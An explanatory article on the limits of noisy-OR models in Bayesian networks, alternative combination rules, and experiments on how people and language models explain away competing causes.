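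A cause may also have an effect only when another cause is present. In Henrion and Druzdzel's fire example, smoke has probability 0.5 when there is both flammable material and an ignition source, and 0.01 otherwise. A modeller who sets each cause's strength from the case where it is present alone gets zero for both. The noisy-OR then gives smoke a probability of 0.01 in every case, so seeing smoke leaves the probability of an ignition source at 0.1, when it should rise to 0.55. Strengths of 0.29 would give the right probability when both causes are present, but flammable material alone would then produce smoke 30 percent of the time. Finding flammable material after seeing smoke would also lower belief in an ignition source, when it should raise it.

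### When does a wrong entry matter?

The noisy-OR has the same wrong entry in every row of the cat table, but its error ranges from about 0.01 to 0.35. This is because each entry describes one combination of causes, and it can affect a belief only to the extent that the combination is probable.

Let w be the probability that the noisy-OR gives to the combination after the evidence. Let k be the true probability of what the visitor observed, given that combination, divided by the noisy-OR's figure. Correcting the entry multiplies the combination's weight by k and leaves all other weights alone, so

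true probability of the combination = k × w / (1 − w + k × w)

When w is small and k is not too large, the correction is about (k − 1) × w. After finding prints, the noisy-OR gives "both cats" a probability w of 0.07, and k is 0.5 / 0.981, or 0.51. The corrected probability is 0.037, which hardly changes the overall result. After finding no prints, k is 0.5 / 0.019, or 26, but w is only 0.0005, so the corrected probability is only 0.014. Meeting the Persian as well raises w to 0.022, and with the same k the corrected probability is 0.37.

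The errors can be worse for missing effects because the table entries there are small, so k can become very large. If the Persian left prints 99.9 percent of the time, the noisy-OR would give a clean floor a probability of 0.0002 with both cats present. If the true figure were 0.005, a difference of about half a percentage point, the tabby's probability after a search that found no prints and a meeting with the Persian would again be 0.37 instead of 0.022.

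w is also larger when the causes often occur together. If half of Persian owners also keep a tabby, the probability of "both cats" given the prints alone is 0.34. Correcting the entry then lowers the tabby's probability from 0.56 to 0.48, even if no one has seen the Persian yet.

Predictions from causes to effects are less sensitive to the error. The overall probability of prints changes by the error in the entry times the prior probability of the combination, here 0.481 × 0.02, so it falls only from 0.283 to 0.274. The probability that the neighbour who is right 90 percent of the time reports prints falls by even less, 0.008. Kaemingk explains that as an entry varies, the probability of an effect follows a straight line, while the probability of a cause given its effect follows a hyperbola. With the hyperbola, how much an error matters depends mainly on where the bend lies, because the curve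 is steep on one side of it and nearly flat on the other.

### How well do noisy-ORs do in practice?

Modellers often use a noisy-OR even where they suspect some interaction, because the alternative is to ask an expert for every entry in the probability table. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, cite two reviews of published networks. Experts supplied at least some of the probabilities in 59 of 69 environmental risk networks, and in 18 of those the modellers learned no probabilities from data. Experts also supplied at least some of the probabilities in 36 of 44 ecosystem services networks. When a process is a noisy-OR, people also describe it more accurately by estimating the strength of each cause than by filling in the whole table. This seems to work better when the strengths exclude the leak than when they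 include it.

To find out how common such tables are, Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2013, *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks*) wrote an algorithm that fits a noisy-MAX to an existing table. They applied it to the established networks Alarm (patient monitoring), Hailfinder (severe weather forecasting) and Hepar II (liver disease diagnosis). In two of the three, a noisy-MAX fit up to half of the tables well. This was true both of tables from experts and of tables learned from data.

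That result is better than the strict equations would suggest, but at least half of the tables still don't fit well. A good fit also doesn't guarantee accurate diagnosis. In the earlier cough example, two tables that differed by less than three percentage points gave likelihood ratios of 0.14 and 0.5 for tuberculosis.

A more direct test is to replace a network's probability tables with noisy-OR ones and see whether the answers get worse. Bolt and van der Gaag (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model*, did this with a real network of moderate size whose builders had filled in the tables by hand. On real cases, the noisy-OR version performed no worse than the original.

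Other studies had found similarly small effects, and Woudenberg and van der Gaag (2011) tried to explain why in *Using the noisy-OR model can be harmful ... but it often is not*. They concluded that careless use of the model can substantially reduce a network's performance, but that the model also works in situations it wasn't designed for. In a later paper, *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks* (2015), they analysed mathematically how the probabilities calculated by the model affect a network's output. They found that careless use can leave the output poorly calibrated, so that, for example, events given a probability of 80 percent happen much more or less often than that. But they also found that under some conditions modellers can justify using a noisy-OR purely for convenience, even when its assumptions are false.

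The formula for w and k suggests how both findings can be true. The cat example went most wrong in cases like that of a patient who has one confirmed disease but lacks its usual symptom. Such patients are rare, so they have little effect on a score averaged over many patients. A network can therefore pass an overall test and still give poor results for particular combinations. Anyone relying on a noisy-OR should test it on cases where one cause is already known.

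### How the combination rule fixes the sign

Models with independence of causal influence can combine the mechanisms by rules other than OR. With two-state causes, the rule can be any function that determines whether the effect occurs for each pattern of working mechanisms. There are 16 such rules for two causes and 256 for three. *A generic qualitative characterization of independence of causal influence* (van Gerven, Lucas and van der Weide, 2008) shows which rules make causes compete and which make them support each other, regardless of how strong the causes are.

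For two causes that were independent beforehand, with no leak, the signs are:

| The effect occurs if | Dependence after seeing the effect | Dependence after finding it missing |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mechanism works (OR) | Negative | None |
| Both mechanisms work (AND) | None | Negative |
| Exactly one mechanism works | Negative | Positive |

AND reverses the pattern of OR, making causes independent when the effect occurs and dependent when it does not. Suppose a forest is dry with probability 0.2 and someone drops a lit cigarette with probability 0.1, and a fire needs both mechanisms, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. A fire means that both causes were present, so learning about one adds nothing about the other. If there is no fire, the probability that someone dropped a cigarette falls to 0.087. If we also learn that the forest was dry, it falls to 0.030, but if the forest was wet,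 it returns to 0.1, because a cigarette could not have started a fire there. AND has positive additive synergy, unlike OR. According to van Gerven and colleagues, an earlier model used AND for the joint effect of antibiotics on the bacteria that cause pneumonia in ventilated patients.

In the main example, two drugs cancel each other. A patient has dangerously high blood pressure from a kidney infection and, without treatment, a 0.9 chance of fatal body failure. A blood pressure drug is effective in 30 percent of patients and the antibiotic rifampin in 60 percent. The patient survives if exactly one drug is effective but dies if both are. The chance of survival is 0.10 without treatment, 0.37 with the blood pressure drug, 0.64 with rifampin and 0.568 with both. A noisy-OR would predict 0.748 for both.

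The determinant is −0.18 for survival and +0.162 for death. (An early example in the paper prints the survival value as +0.18, but its formula and a later example have the minus sign.) To see what these signs mean for belief, suppose doctors give each drug to half of these patients, independently.

| Evidence | Blood pressure drug, noisy-OR | Blood pressure drug, cancelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patient died | 0.41 | 0.46 |
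| Patient died and had taken rifampin | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Patient survived and had taken rifampin | 0.54 | 0.47 |

An investigator who learns that a dead patient had taken rifampin should become more suspicious that the patient had also taken the other drug. Under the noisy-OR, learning about the rifampin would not change the investigator's suspicion. In the last row, the cancelling rule lowers belief below its starting point of 0.5, which a noisy-OR cannot do.

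For most rules, the signs depend on the strengths. Van Gerven and colleagues see this as an advantage when choosing a rule, because an expert who knows the signs can exclude most candidates without estimating any probabilities. For instance, the signs for the two drugs exclude both OR and AND.

### Causes that prevent the effect

A preventive cause can act in two ways. In the earlier section on tables, we treated a cleaner's absence as one more cause of prints. This keeps the noisy-OR equations and requires one number per cause.

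Vomlel tested this relabelling on 1987 Reuters news stories, using the words in a story to predict whether it belonged to a topic. Letting words count against a topic as well as for it changed accuracy on only one of eight topics, from 89.5 to 90.0 percent, and made no difference when the model also counted how often each word appeared. Vomlel suggests these stories contain few words that are good evidence against a topic. Logistic regression, which allows both kinds of influence, was the most accurate on six of the eight topics.

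Modeling a cleaner who wipes away a cat's prints requires a different rule, because prints remain only if something produced them and the cleaner did not remove them. Suppose the cleaner removes all the prints half the time and the visitor has ruled out a tabby. Finding prints then multiplies the odds of a Persian by 0.4525 / 0.025, or 18.1, the same as without a cleaner. But finding no prints multiplies them by only 0.5475 / 0.975, or 0.56, instead of 0.1. The Persian's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.12 with a cleaner, and to 0.024 without one.

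Adding the cleaner to the model removes the noisy-OR's simplest limit, that a missing effect always multiplies the odds of a cause by that cause's failure probability. It requires only one extra number, but the modeller has to know that the cleaner acts on the prints and not on some separate source of them.

### Changing the rule without adding many numbers

Srinivas's model allows any deterministic rule for combining causes, and the causes can have any number of states. The modeller starts with a rule that is roughly right and adds failures to its inputs. In a digital circuit, for example, each component's rule is its truth table, and every wire has a small chance of failing. Each cause needs one number for each state that a failure can produce, so the total still grows in proportion to the number of causes.

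Without the OR, a program filling in the table has to compare every combination of causes with every combination of mechanism outputs. For ten two-state causes, that takes about a million comparisons, while a noisy-OR needs one product for each of 1,024 rows. Vomlel objects to another restriction, that when an input fails, the chance of each wrong value cannot depend on the true value. Under this restriction, a high dose and a low dose of a drug would be equally likely to do nothing.

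Which limits disappear depends on the new rule, but we still can't choose every probability in the table freely. With the cats' strengths, a rule that needs exactly one mechanism to work gives prints a probability of 0.26 with both cats, or 0.30 if strays can still leave prints independently, instead of the 0.5 we wanted.

The noisy threshold model covers causes that need each other. In this model, the effect occurs if at least k mechanisms work. OR is the case k = 1, and AND is the case where k equals the number of causes. Jurgelenaite, Heskes and Lucas propose the model in *Noisy Threshold Functions for Modelling Causal Independence in Bayesian Networks*. Their motivating example is a rule that diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis if at least four of seven criteria are present. They acknowledge that these criteria are signs of the disease, not causes.

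The threshold model needs one strength per cause and a value for k. The effect is impossible with fewer than k causes present, so its probability is zero in 64 of the 128 rows in the arthritis example. The noisy-OR equations would make it zero in the other rows too, because no single cause can produce the effect. The threshold model therefore drops the equation for every set of k or more causes. A leak counts as another cause that is always present, and when it works it adds one towards k.

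Calculating a row means finding the probability that at least k mechanisms work. Adding up every pattern soon becomes impractical, because 20 causes have 184,756 patterns with exactly ten working mechanisms. A program can instead add the causes one at a time:

P(l work) = P(l of the others work) × (1 − p_i) + P(l − 1 of the others work) × p_i

With three causes A, B and C, k = 2, and C known to be present, the determinant for A and B is −p_A × p_B × p_C² when the effect occurs and −p_A × p_B × (1 − p_C)² when it doesn't. A and B therefore compete in both cases, unless C always works or never does. Critics of the noisy-OR want this negative dependence when the effect is absent, and here it follows from how the causes act. Additive synergy is proportional to 1 − 2 × p_C, so A and B reinforce each other if p_C is below 1/2 and overlap if it is above 1/2.

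Adding a cause still never makes the effect less likely, so observing the effect still cannot lower a cause's probability below its prior. The upper limit on how far the observation can raise that probability changes more. Without a leak, if exactly k − 1 other causes are present, observing the effect proves that the cause in question is present too. In a noisy-OR, the effect proves a cause only when all the others are absent.

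### Effects that come in degrees

The noisy-MAX, which CPCS uses for diseases of different severity, seems to relax less than these models. For each level y, it is still a product:

P(effect at level y or below | causes) = product over the causes present of P(cause i produces level y or below)

A leak adds one more factor. Dividing the levels into "y or below" and "above y" gives a noisy-OR, so all the earlier noisy-OR equations hold at every such division. A two-state cause requires one parameter for each level above the lowest.

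But the limits change when an observer sees an exact level. Suppose prints can be absent, few or many. A Persian leaves many with probability 0.8 and few with 0.1, and a tabby leaves many with 0.7 and few with 0.1. Strays leave a few in 5 percent of houses and never many. The chance of finding a few prints is the chance of "few or none" minus the chance of "none". With the Persian alone it is 0.2 − 0.095 = 0.105, and with both cats it is 0.06 − 0.019 = 0.041. If a visitor who has met the Persian finds only a few prints, the tabby's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.042, because two cats would probably have left more.

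This takes the belief below the floor even though neither cat interferes with the other. The floor still holds for a visitor who learns only that there are prints. Recording an effect only as present or absent therefore discards evidence that can count against a cause.

### Adding numbers for the causes that interact

A different approach keeps the noisy-OR for most combinations and asks for extra numbers where causes interact. The repair that changes only the last column of the table is the smallest version of this. The recursive noisy-OR, which Lemmer and Gossink introduced in 2004, lets an expert supply the probability for any combination and builds the larger ones from it. For three causes, using numbers that exclude the leak, the rule is

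P(absent | A, B, C) = P(absent | A, B) × P(absent | B, C) × P(absent | A, C) / (P(absent | A) × P(absent | B) × P(absent | C))

If no pair is given its own number, this model reduces to the ordinary noisy-OR. In the muddy garden, where the Persian fails to leave prints only when the tabby does too, an expert would set the probability of a clean floor with both cats at 0.1, instead of 0.02. Adding a fox that leaves prints half the time then gives 0.05, where the noisy-OR gives 0.01. Each number supplied for a combination of causes replaces one equation and also corrects the larger combinations that contain it. Every separate correction needs another number, up to as many as the full table holds.

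Anand and Downs, in *An Empirical Validation of Recursive Noisy OR (RNOR) Rule for Asthma Prediction*, explain that the rule allows two kinds of interaction. *Synergy* makes the effect more likely than under the noisy-OR. *Interference* makes it less likely, but adding a cause still raises its probability. With either, seeing the effect still cannot lower belief in independent causes below the prior, but the causes no longer have to stay independent when the effect is absent. *Inhibition*, where adding a cause lowers the probability of the effect, as with the cats that keep each other indoors, can produce impossible results under the rule.

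Anand and Downs tested the recursive rule on medical records, using facts recorded before a child was two to predict asthma after the age of five. They used 11,000 cases for training and 5,187 for testing. The probability table for asthma covered ten direct causes, and most of its rows matched no children in the training data, so the software had filled in a probability of 0.5. They kept the rows that had data and used the recursive rule to calculate the rest.

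Accuracy was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen child with asthma above a randomly chosen child without it.

| Model | 5,187 test cases | Second set, about 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Table learned from data | 0.726 | 0.637 |
| Recursive noisy-OR | 0.724 | 0.629 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.697 | 0.612 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The noisy-OR performed almost as well even though the causes suited it badly. They included the child's sex and race. They also included both wheezing and hospital admission for wheezing, which can hardly act through independent mechanisms. But the test measured only how well the models ranked the children, so it would not have detected poor calibration.

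Inhibition did occur in these data. For boys who had taken certain drugs and had a chest X-ray, the three ratios in the recursive formula were 1.0034, 1.03 and 0.969. Their product is slightly above 1, which would make the probability of asthma negative. In such rows, Anand and Downs either left the probability at 0.5 or used the ordinary noisy-OR, and the choice made almost no difference to the results. They suggest the formula could also be used to detect inhibition in large datasets.

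Woudenberg, Van Der Gaag and Rademaker (2015) found that using the noisy-OR is particularly harmful when causes cancel each other, so they designed a separate model for such cases in *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering*. They illustrate it with an application in pharmacology. Like the noisy-OR, the model needs few numbers and doesn't require experts to judge combinations of causes that they find hard to imagine. It drops the assumption that another cause never makes the effect less likely, which the floor at the prior depends on.

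Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) make the most flexible of these proposals in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*. They consider independent influence usually too rigid to represent what experts believe about complex systems, so they divide the causes into blocks. Causes in the same block share one mechanism, which can respond to them in any way, while the mechanisms of different blocks remain independent. This relaxes the formal condition that each mechanism depends on only one cause.

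If OR combines the blocks, the noisy-OR equation still holds between causes in different blocks but not within a block. The indoor cats would form one block, with probabilities of 0.9 for the Persian alone, 0.8 for the tabby alone and 0.474 for both. With the leak of 0.05, the probability for both gives the 0.5 that the noisy-OR could not produce. Ten causes in five pairs need three numbers per pair and a leak, 16 in all. A noisy-OR needs 11, and a free table needs 1,024, as does a single block of all ten causes with a leak.

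The limits on belief hold between blocks but need not hold within them. After finding no prints, a visitor who meets the Persian should change their belief about the tabby but not about a fox in another block. After finding prints, meeting the Persian can push the probability of the tabby below its prior, but seeing a fox cannot. The modeller has to know which causes interact before choosing the blocks, because an interaction between causes in different blocks will produce the same errors as before.

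## Do people and language models reason within these limits?

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people explain away too little. After seeing an effect and learning that one cause was present, people lower their belief in the other causes by less than they should, or not at all. Rottman and Hastie reviewed the evidence in 2014, and Rehder and Waldmann found the same pattern in 2017. But how far belief should fall depends on the priors, the strengths and the leak. Many experimenters never state these, so we often can't tell how large the error is, or whether there is one.

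### The mosquito experiment

Cruz and colleagues told their participants all the probabilities. In the mosquito example from the first section, the three kinds of mosquito are Reb, Mar and Murb. Their bites are the only causes of the illness, Ling fever, so the leak is zero. Each kind of bite has a prior of 0.7, and the strengths are 0.9 for Reb, 0.5 for Mar and 0.1 for Murb. A purple rash appears in 90 percent of people with the fever and 10 percent of people without it, so its report ratio is 9.

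Fifty people took part online, and 37 remained after checks on speed, attention and English. In each question, participants read about someone who had or lacked the fever, or had or lacked the rash. They then learned whether a Reb mosquito had bitten this person, and judged whether that made a Mar bite more likely, less likely or neither. A second version swapped Reb and Mar, so each of the eight conditions received 74 answers. The percentages below are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

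| Evidence | Other bite | Correct change, in points | "Lower" | "Same" | "Higher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Yes | −3.9 | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Fever | No | +16.1 | 1% | 32% | 66% |
| Rash | Yes | −3.3 | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Rash | No | +12.3 | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| No fever | Yes | 0 | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| No fever | No | 0 | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| No rash | Yes | +4.1 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| No rash | No | −3.9 | 27% | 53% | 20% |

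(For the two rash conditions, the paper prints changes of 4.6 and 11.0 points. Those figures start from belief after a confirmed fever instead of belief after a rash, so the table corrects them.)

Most answers were right in the two conditions where the correct change exceeds 10 points. Cruz and colleagues suggest that people notice a change only when it is large enough to matter to them. But these are also the only conditions where ruling out one cause leaves a positive sign unexplained, so people may find that kind of inference easier.

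When the fever is absent, a noisy-OR implies that learning about one bite should not change how likely the other is. When participants learned that one bite had occurred, half the answers matched this, but 42 percent said that the other bite became less likely, which is the answer critics of the noisy-OR prefer. Cruz and colleagues suggest that some participants assumed the bites reinforce each other's effect. Those participants should also have said that ruling out one bite made the other more likely, but only 24 percent of answers did.

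People did worst when the rash was missing and one bite was known to have occurred. As with the neighbour's report of no prints, the known bite should weaken the missing rash as evidence against the other bite, making that bite slightly more likely. Only 7 percent of answers were right, and 54 percent were the opposite. Cruz and colleagues compare this to the errors people make with double negatives, because the known bite is evidence against negative evidence.

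A simpler explanation also fits the table. Many participants may have assumed that one bite always makes another less likely. In all four conditions with a bite, only 7 or 8 percent of answers were "higher", whatever the evidence about the fever. The assumption gives the right direction when there is a fever or a rash and the wrong one when the rash is missing.

### How large should the change be?

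The correct falls in this experiment are small because learning of another cause can't lower a bite's probability below its prior. The probability of a Mar bite starts at 0.70, and the fever raises it only to 0.75. Learning of a Reb bite can remove no more than that gain, and it lowers the probability to 0.71. Cruz and colleagues calculate that with three equally common and equally strong causes, the correct change rarely exceeds 20 points. People whose beliefs are too coarse to register a change of that size would report none, and an experimenter could mistake this for a failure to explain away.

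This defence doesn't work for experiments with two rare, strong causes. Suppose each of two causes has prior b and always produces the effect, and there is no leak. Observing the effect raises the probability of each cause to 1 / (2 − b), and learning that the other is present returns it to b. This drop is 7 percentage points for a prior of 0.7, 17 for 0.5 and 36 for 0.2.

*Explanation and argument* (Tešić, 2020) reports an experiment that Tešić ran with Alice Liefgreen and David Lagnado, using these three priors. The 453 participants each read one of three stories. In one, a light comes on if either of two tossed coins lands heads. In another, it comes on if either of two balls drawn from containers is copper. In the third, a dinner guest drinks wine if either of two friends brings some. Larger falls in probability were easier to notice, but most participants missed even the largest. When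 the correct fall was 36 points, 36 percent of participants said that the probability would decrease, compared with about 20 percent when it was 17 or 7 points.

*Explaining away* (Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado, 2018) measured the shortfall in an earlier coin experiment. One group was given coins with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 of landing heads. With the light on, learning that the other coin had landed heads should have lowered these coins' probabilities by 51 and 26 points, but participants lowered them by only 14 and 11 points on average. With fair coins, the correct fall was 17 points, and the average answer hardly changed. Misreading may explain some of the first group's shortfall, since only 47 percent of that group stated both priors correctly and many confused heads with tails.

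Other groups had three coins and two lights, and the middle coin could turn on either light. When both lights are on, learning that the first coin landed heads makes it less likely that the middle coin did, which makes it more likely that the third coin landed heads. The same reasoning applied in the earlier example of Harry's sneezing, where a dog's bark made a cold more likely. At most 8 percent of participants answered both questions about such chains correctly, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing.

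### Why do people explain away too little?

One explanation is that people reason correctly from a mistaken belief that the causes are related. Tešić applies this to an experiment by Rottman and Hastie in which two independent causes each had a probability of 0.25. Participants instead judged that one cause had a probability of 0.45 if the other was present and 0.35 if it was absent. Given those beliefs, learning, after seeing the effect, that the second cause was present should have moved the probability of the first from 0.54 to 0.55. Their answers moved from 0.58 to 0.56, so they explained away about as much as their beliefs implied.

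Rehder and Waldmann trace such beliefs to associative reasoning, or "rich get richer", where the presence of one thing makes everything linked to it seem more likely. The mutation sampler, a theory of how this might happen, proposes that people imagine a few possible cases, starting from one where everything is present or everything is absent. Their answers would be correct if they imagined enough cases, but a short run contains too many where the causes occur together. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted the theory to the answers of 48 students from Rehder and Waldmann's experiment. The theory fitted slightly better than correct reasoning from a fixed set of probabilities, with an average of about four imagined cases. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) shows that the theory also reproduces a similar error about two effects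 of a single cause.

Neither explanation works well for the coins. At least 81 percent of each group in the 2018 experiment correctly said that one coin's result doesn't affect the other's, yet participants still explained away too little. Tešić proposes two other strategies for such cases.

In the first reading, people treat a probability as a fixed property of the object. They reason that a light coming on elsewhere can't change a coin with a 0.2 chance of landing heads, so they keep answering 0.2. Tešić expected this reading to be most common for coins and least common for dinner guests. Among those who stated the priors correctly, 61 percent never moved from the prior in the coin story, 50 percent in the ball story and 45 percent in the dinner story.

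In the second strategy, people reason that one of two causes must have produced the effect, so each has a probability of 0.5. Half of those with priors of 0.2 gave this answer for both causes. So did 14 percent of those with priors of 0.7, so seeing the effect lowered their belief in its causes. This breaks the rule that observing an effect never lowers the probability of an independent cause that can only make the effect more likely.

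Either strategy can come close to the right answer. For two causes that always produce the effect, splitting the probability equally is off by less than 0.1 if the priors are below about 0.33, and so is staying at the prior if the priors are above about 0.63.

Together, the two strategies match 78 percent of the wrong answers from participants who had stated the priors correctly. That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because with priors of 0.5 both strategies predict 0.5, the same answer that someone not thinking about the question would give. But the data do show that most participants went wrong before they had to explain anything away. Only 13 of the 386 who had stated the priors correctly gave the right probabilities after seeing the effect, and nearly all of those 13 went on to explain away correctly. Most of the others had not raised their belief by the right amount,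 and those who had not raised it at all had no increase to reverse.

### Treating rival causes as exclusive

Splitting the probability equally would be correct if exactly one of the causes had to be true. Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado found that people make the same assumption when they judge evidence. Their paper, *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, reports that people wrongly think evidence supports neither of two hypotheses that predict it equally well.

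In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our "Fixed Pie" Approach to Truth*, a chemical test has a 94 percent chance of being positive if Ann has handled explosives, and the same chance if she has handled a deck of cards, as she says she did. People correctly answered that a positive result supports both claims only 40 percent of the time. They answered that it was impossible to tell about as often.

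The example gives no priors, so suppose each claim has a probability of 0.2, the claims are independent, and nothing else makes the test positive. A positive result then multiplies the odds of explosives by about 5 and raises their probability to 0.56. If Ann proves that she handled the cards, the probability of explosives falls to 0.21, just above the floor. Someone who thinks only one claim can be true would lower it to zero.

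More than 80 percent of answers were correct when the test was negative. We would expect this if the difficulty comes from competition between the causes, because under a noisy-OR a negative result counts against each cause separately.

In a second experiment, 193 participants considered an athlete who had tested positive and might have taken steroids or consumed a similar substance in a soy drink. Telling participants that both explanations could be false improved their answers only slightly. Those who answered "cannot tell" were as confident as those who answered correctly, so they were probably not just expressing doubt. In a third experiment, with 201 participants, stating the false-positive rate made no meaningful difference.

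The mistake can affect real trials. A court convicted a man of firing a gun partly because of a single particle of gunshot residue in his coat pocket. A judge later overturned the conviction after the defence argued that police mishandling was equally likely to have put it there. Pilditch and colleagues point out that both explanations could have been true, or neither, so the particle may still have been evidence that he fired the gun. Lagnado (2021) finds in *Competing Causes* that legal experts also commit the fallacy, although ordinary people are fairly good at judging which way evidence should move their beliefs.

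### Language models on two-cause tasks

Researchers have also used Rehder and Waldmann's experiment to test language models. In each task, the model reads a description of two causes of one effect in economics, weather or sociology. For instance, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The model then reads what someone has observed and estimates the probability of something else, from 0 to 100. Of the eleven questions, three are about the effect, two are about one cause given only the other, and six are about a cause given that the effect is present or absent.

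The tasks give no priors or causal strengths, so most questions have no correct number. But the noisy-OR's limits hold whatever the numbers are. If two causes are independent, learning that one is present should never raise belief in the other when the effect is present, and should not change it when the effect is absent or unknown.

Dettki and colleagues compared the 48 students with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. The students treated the causes as positively related and explained away only weakly, and not at all when the effect was absent. GPT-4o explained away most, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rated one cause of an observed effect *more* likely when the other was present, which a noisy-OR with independent causes rules out.

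The comparison may understate how much people explain away. The language models gave a number, but the students used a slider that started at 50, which could have pulled their answers towards the middle and shrunk the differences between those answers.

Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, extended the test to more than 20 language models. Some appeared at several settings, including the GPT-5 family at different levels of reasoning effort, which made 30 sets of answers. In 27 of them, learning of one cause of an observed effect lowered belief in the other, and in 24 it did so by more than in people. (The paper prints the human difference as both 0.00 and 0.09. A later study using the same human data puts it at about 0.1.)

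Dettki also fitted a leaky noisy-OR to each set of answers, choosing the prior, strengths and leak that best reproduced them. Where explaining away was strong and the causes stayed independent, the fitted leaks were 0 to 0.1 and the strengths 0.75 to 0.99. Where explaining away was weak or the causes were not independent, the leaks were 0.15 to 0.62 and the strengths 0.25 to 0.82.

People's weak explaining away may not be an error, because someone who thinks the effect often has causes other than these two should explain away weakly. If both causes have a prior of 0.5, a leak of 0.05 and strengths of 0.9, the probability of one cause given the effect is 0.95 when the other is absent and 0.52 when it is present, a difference of 0.43. With a leak of 0.4 and strengths of 0.5, the correct probabilities are 0.64 and 0.55, and the difference of 0.09 is about what people show.

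Treating independent causes as related is an error whatever values the noisy-OR model's parameters take. Eight sets of answers showed this error when Dettki asked for a number directly, and so did the students' answers.

### What a good fit shows

Dettki tested the fit by predicting each of the eleven answers from a noisy-OR fitted to the other ten. The predictions were scored by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than the average answer. The median R² for the language models was 0.933. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest, at 0.277.

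A high score means that a few numbers can summarise the answers, so the answers are consistent with one another. It doesn't show that the person or model reasoned within the limits of a noisy-OR. The students scored 0.937, slightly above the median language model, even though they violated independence. Much of the score comes from easy distinctions, such as knowing that an effect is more likely with two causes than with none.

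A good fit to the noisy-OR also does not rule out other rules. In the study of four language models, Dettki and colleagues used a logistic rule, which adds up log odds, because it consistently fitted better than the noisy-OR.

The questions about a missing effect separate the two rules more clearly. With the average values fitted to the students, the logistic rule gives a cause a probability of 0.29 if the other cause is absent and 0.15 if it is present. A noisy-OR gives the same probability in both cases, which is closer to the students' answers. This is not conclusive, because associative reasoning would raise the second figure and could hide the difference.

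### Irrelevant text and meaningless names

A language model might do well on these tasks by using what it has read about economics or the weather. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested this by replacing the names of the causes and effects with random strings of letters and digits. In other versions, they added irrelevant sentences, such as a remark about interest rates or a line of dummy Latin. They also compared asking for a number directly with asking the model to reason step by step first.

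Most of the more than 20 language models still explained away more than people did and kept the causes independent. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many of them and led to more violations of independence, though fewer than people made. Reasoning step by step largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied widely when it answered directly, but much less when it reasoned first. Nobody has given the altered tasks to people, so we don't know whether irrelevant text would distract them as much. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the results may not carry over.

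The study also measures how much each set of answers depends on the stated causes, by subtracting the fitted leak from the average strength. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash score close to the maximum of 1, which requires strengths near 1 and a leak near 0. When told that "urbanization causes mobility", they answer as if urbanization always causes mobility and nothing outside the description can. People score lower because they allow more for causes that the task doesn't mention.

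The instructions don't say whether to consider such causes, so either reading is reasonable. But the choice affects diagnosis, because the leak limits how much an observed effect can raise belief in a cause.
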